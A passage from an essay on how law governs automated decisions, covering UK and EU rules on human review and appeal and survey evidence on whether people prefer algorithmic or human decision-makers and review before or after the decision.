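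The UK has moved further towards correcting errors afterwards. The provisions on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, let organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. The agency could lawfully use a machine to refuse the rent claim on the first day, and would have to give the claimant a human decision only once she objected.

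Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms automate decisions first and correct errors later. A platform may remove a post automatically, but the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The article sets no fixed number of days, so a post about an election could be restored after the vote.

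All three rules are easier to apply than the *Mathews* test because nobody has to estimate an error rate. But an organisation can comply with the duty to hear objections even if few wronged people object.

### What people choose for themselves

Legislators could also ask the people affected by these decisions what they prefer. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 people in the United States whether they would rather have a person or an algorithm make a decision about them. Each participant read one of four scenarios, about a gift card from a coffee shop, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a fine for a traffic offence. The survey randomly assigned a person or an algorithm as the initial decision-maker and gave information about cost, speed and accuracy. Participants could then keep that decision-maker or switch to the other.

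Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. The authors' summary, Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, breaks the choices down:

| Situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| It was cheaper or offered a larger benefit | 61% |
| Cost and benefit were equal | 43% |
| It was faster | 57% |
| Speed was equal | 48% |
| No information about the accuracy of either | 35% |

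When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% of people picked the more accurate one. But many would accept errors for a better price. The share who chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a person of unknown accuracy rose from 26% when the price was the same to 42% when the algorithm had a better price.

The two accounts of the survey differ on what participants chose when accuracy was equal. According to Brookings, participants split almost evenly. In their article, Bambauer and Risch report that 60% chose the person when both error rates were low and 64% when both were high. If the article's figures are right, many people want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, which would support Mashaw's argument about dignity.

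Higher stakes made people somewhat more likely to want a person to decide. For the traffic fine of several hundred dollars, 56% chose a person, while 56.4% chose the algorithm for the gift card. But 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which matters far more than a gift card, so the stakes can't be the whole explanation.

This survey asked people to choose between a person and a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, tested the choice between review beforehand and correction later, partly to see whether people would accept human review only on appeal, as Cohen and colleagues propose. In the first study, 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between two banks. At one, a person checks the initial decision before the applicant receives it; at the other, a person reviews it if the applicant appeals. The initial decision came from an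 algorithm for some participants and from a person for others. Xia and colleagues conclude that distrust of algorithms leads people to prefer the check beforehand.

That preference is surprising if applicants care only about getting the loan. Suppose the algorithm would approve 60% of applicants, and a person checking every decision would also approve 60%. If everyone the algorithm refuses appeals and a quarter of them win, 70% get a loan. The applicants the algorithm approved don't appeal, so the reviewer can't refuse them.

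The second study, with 974 people, explained part of this advantage to some participants. They read that a human check could change the decision in their favour but could also make it worse, especially if the first decision had been favourable. Participants then rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The effect of the explanation depended on whether a person or an algorithm had made the first decision (F(1, 970) = 18.69, p < 0.001). Xia and colleagues report that they could use the explanation to nudge people towards preferring an appeal. However, the interaction between the explanation and the type of decision-maker accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The explanation also included a disadvantage of checking beforehand, but not that an appeal takes effort or that an applicant may not recognise an error.

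### Why preferences do not set the weights

If one paragraph of explanation can shift people's preferences, those preferences are a weak basis for choosing k. People in Bambauer and Risch's survey also tended to stay with the option they were randomly assigned. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% stayed with it, as did 58% of those who started with a person. A legislator who followed the majority could therefore get a different answer depending on which option the survey assigned first.

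Bambauer and Risch also note that the participants' trade-offs affected nobody else, and don't extend their findings to decisions such as criminal sentences. In a benefits agency, much of the burden falls on other people. When reviewers are close to full capacity, for example, sending them one more case mostly adds to other claimants' waiting time. In the loan example, the extra 10% of applicants who succeed on appeal may include some who can't repay, and the bank or its other customers would cover the losses.

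The average survey participant is also not the person an error hurts most. Someone with savings can reasonably accept a higher risk of a wrongful refusal in return for a faster answer. For the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, the same refusal could mean going without food, and people like them might make up only a few of the 4,000 people in a survey. A majority vote counts their answers the same as everyone else's, while an expected-cost calculation gives more weight to the greater harm they would suffer.

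Surveys are better at showing how people value the procedure. If 60% want a person to decide even when the machine makes no more mistakes, an agency that removes the person takes away something they care about, and this should be counted as a separate loss. Researchers could estimate it by asking people how many more days they would wait for an equally accurate human decision. People who have recently had a claim refused would give more informative answers than people imagining a loan application.
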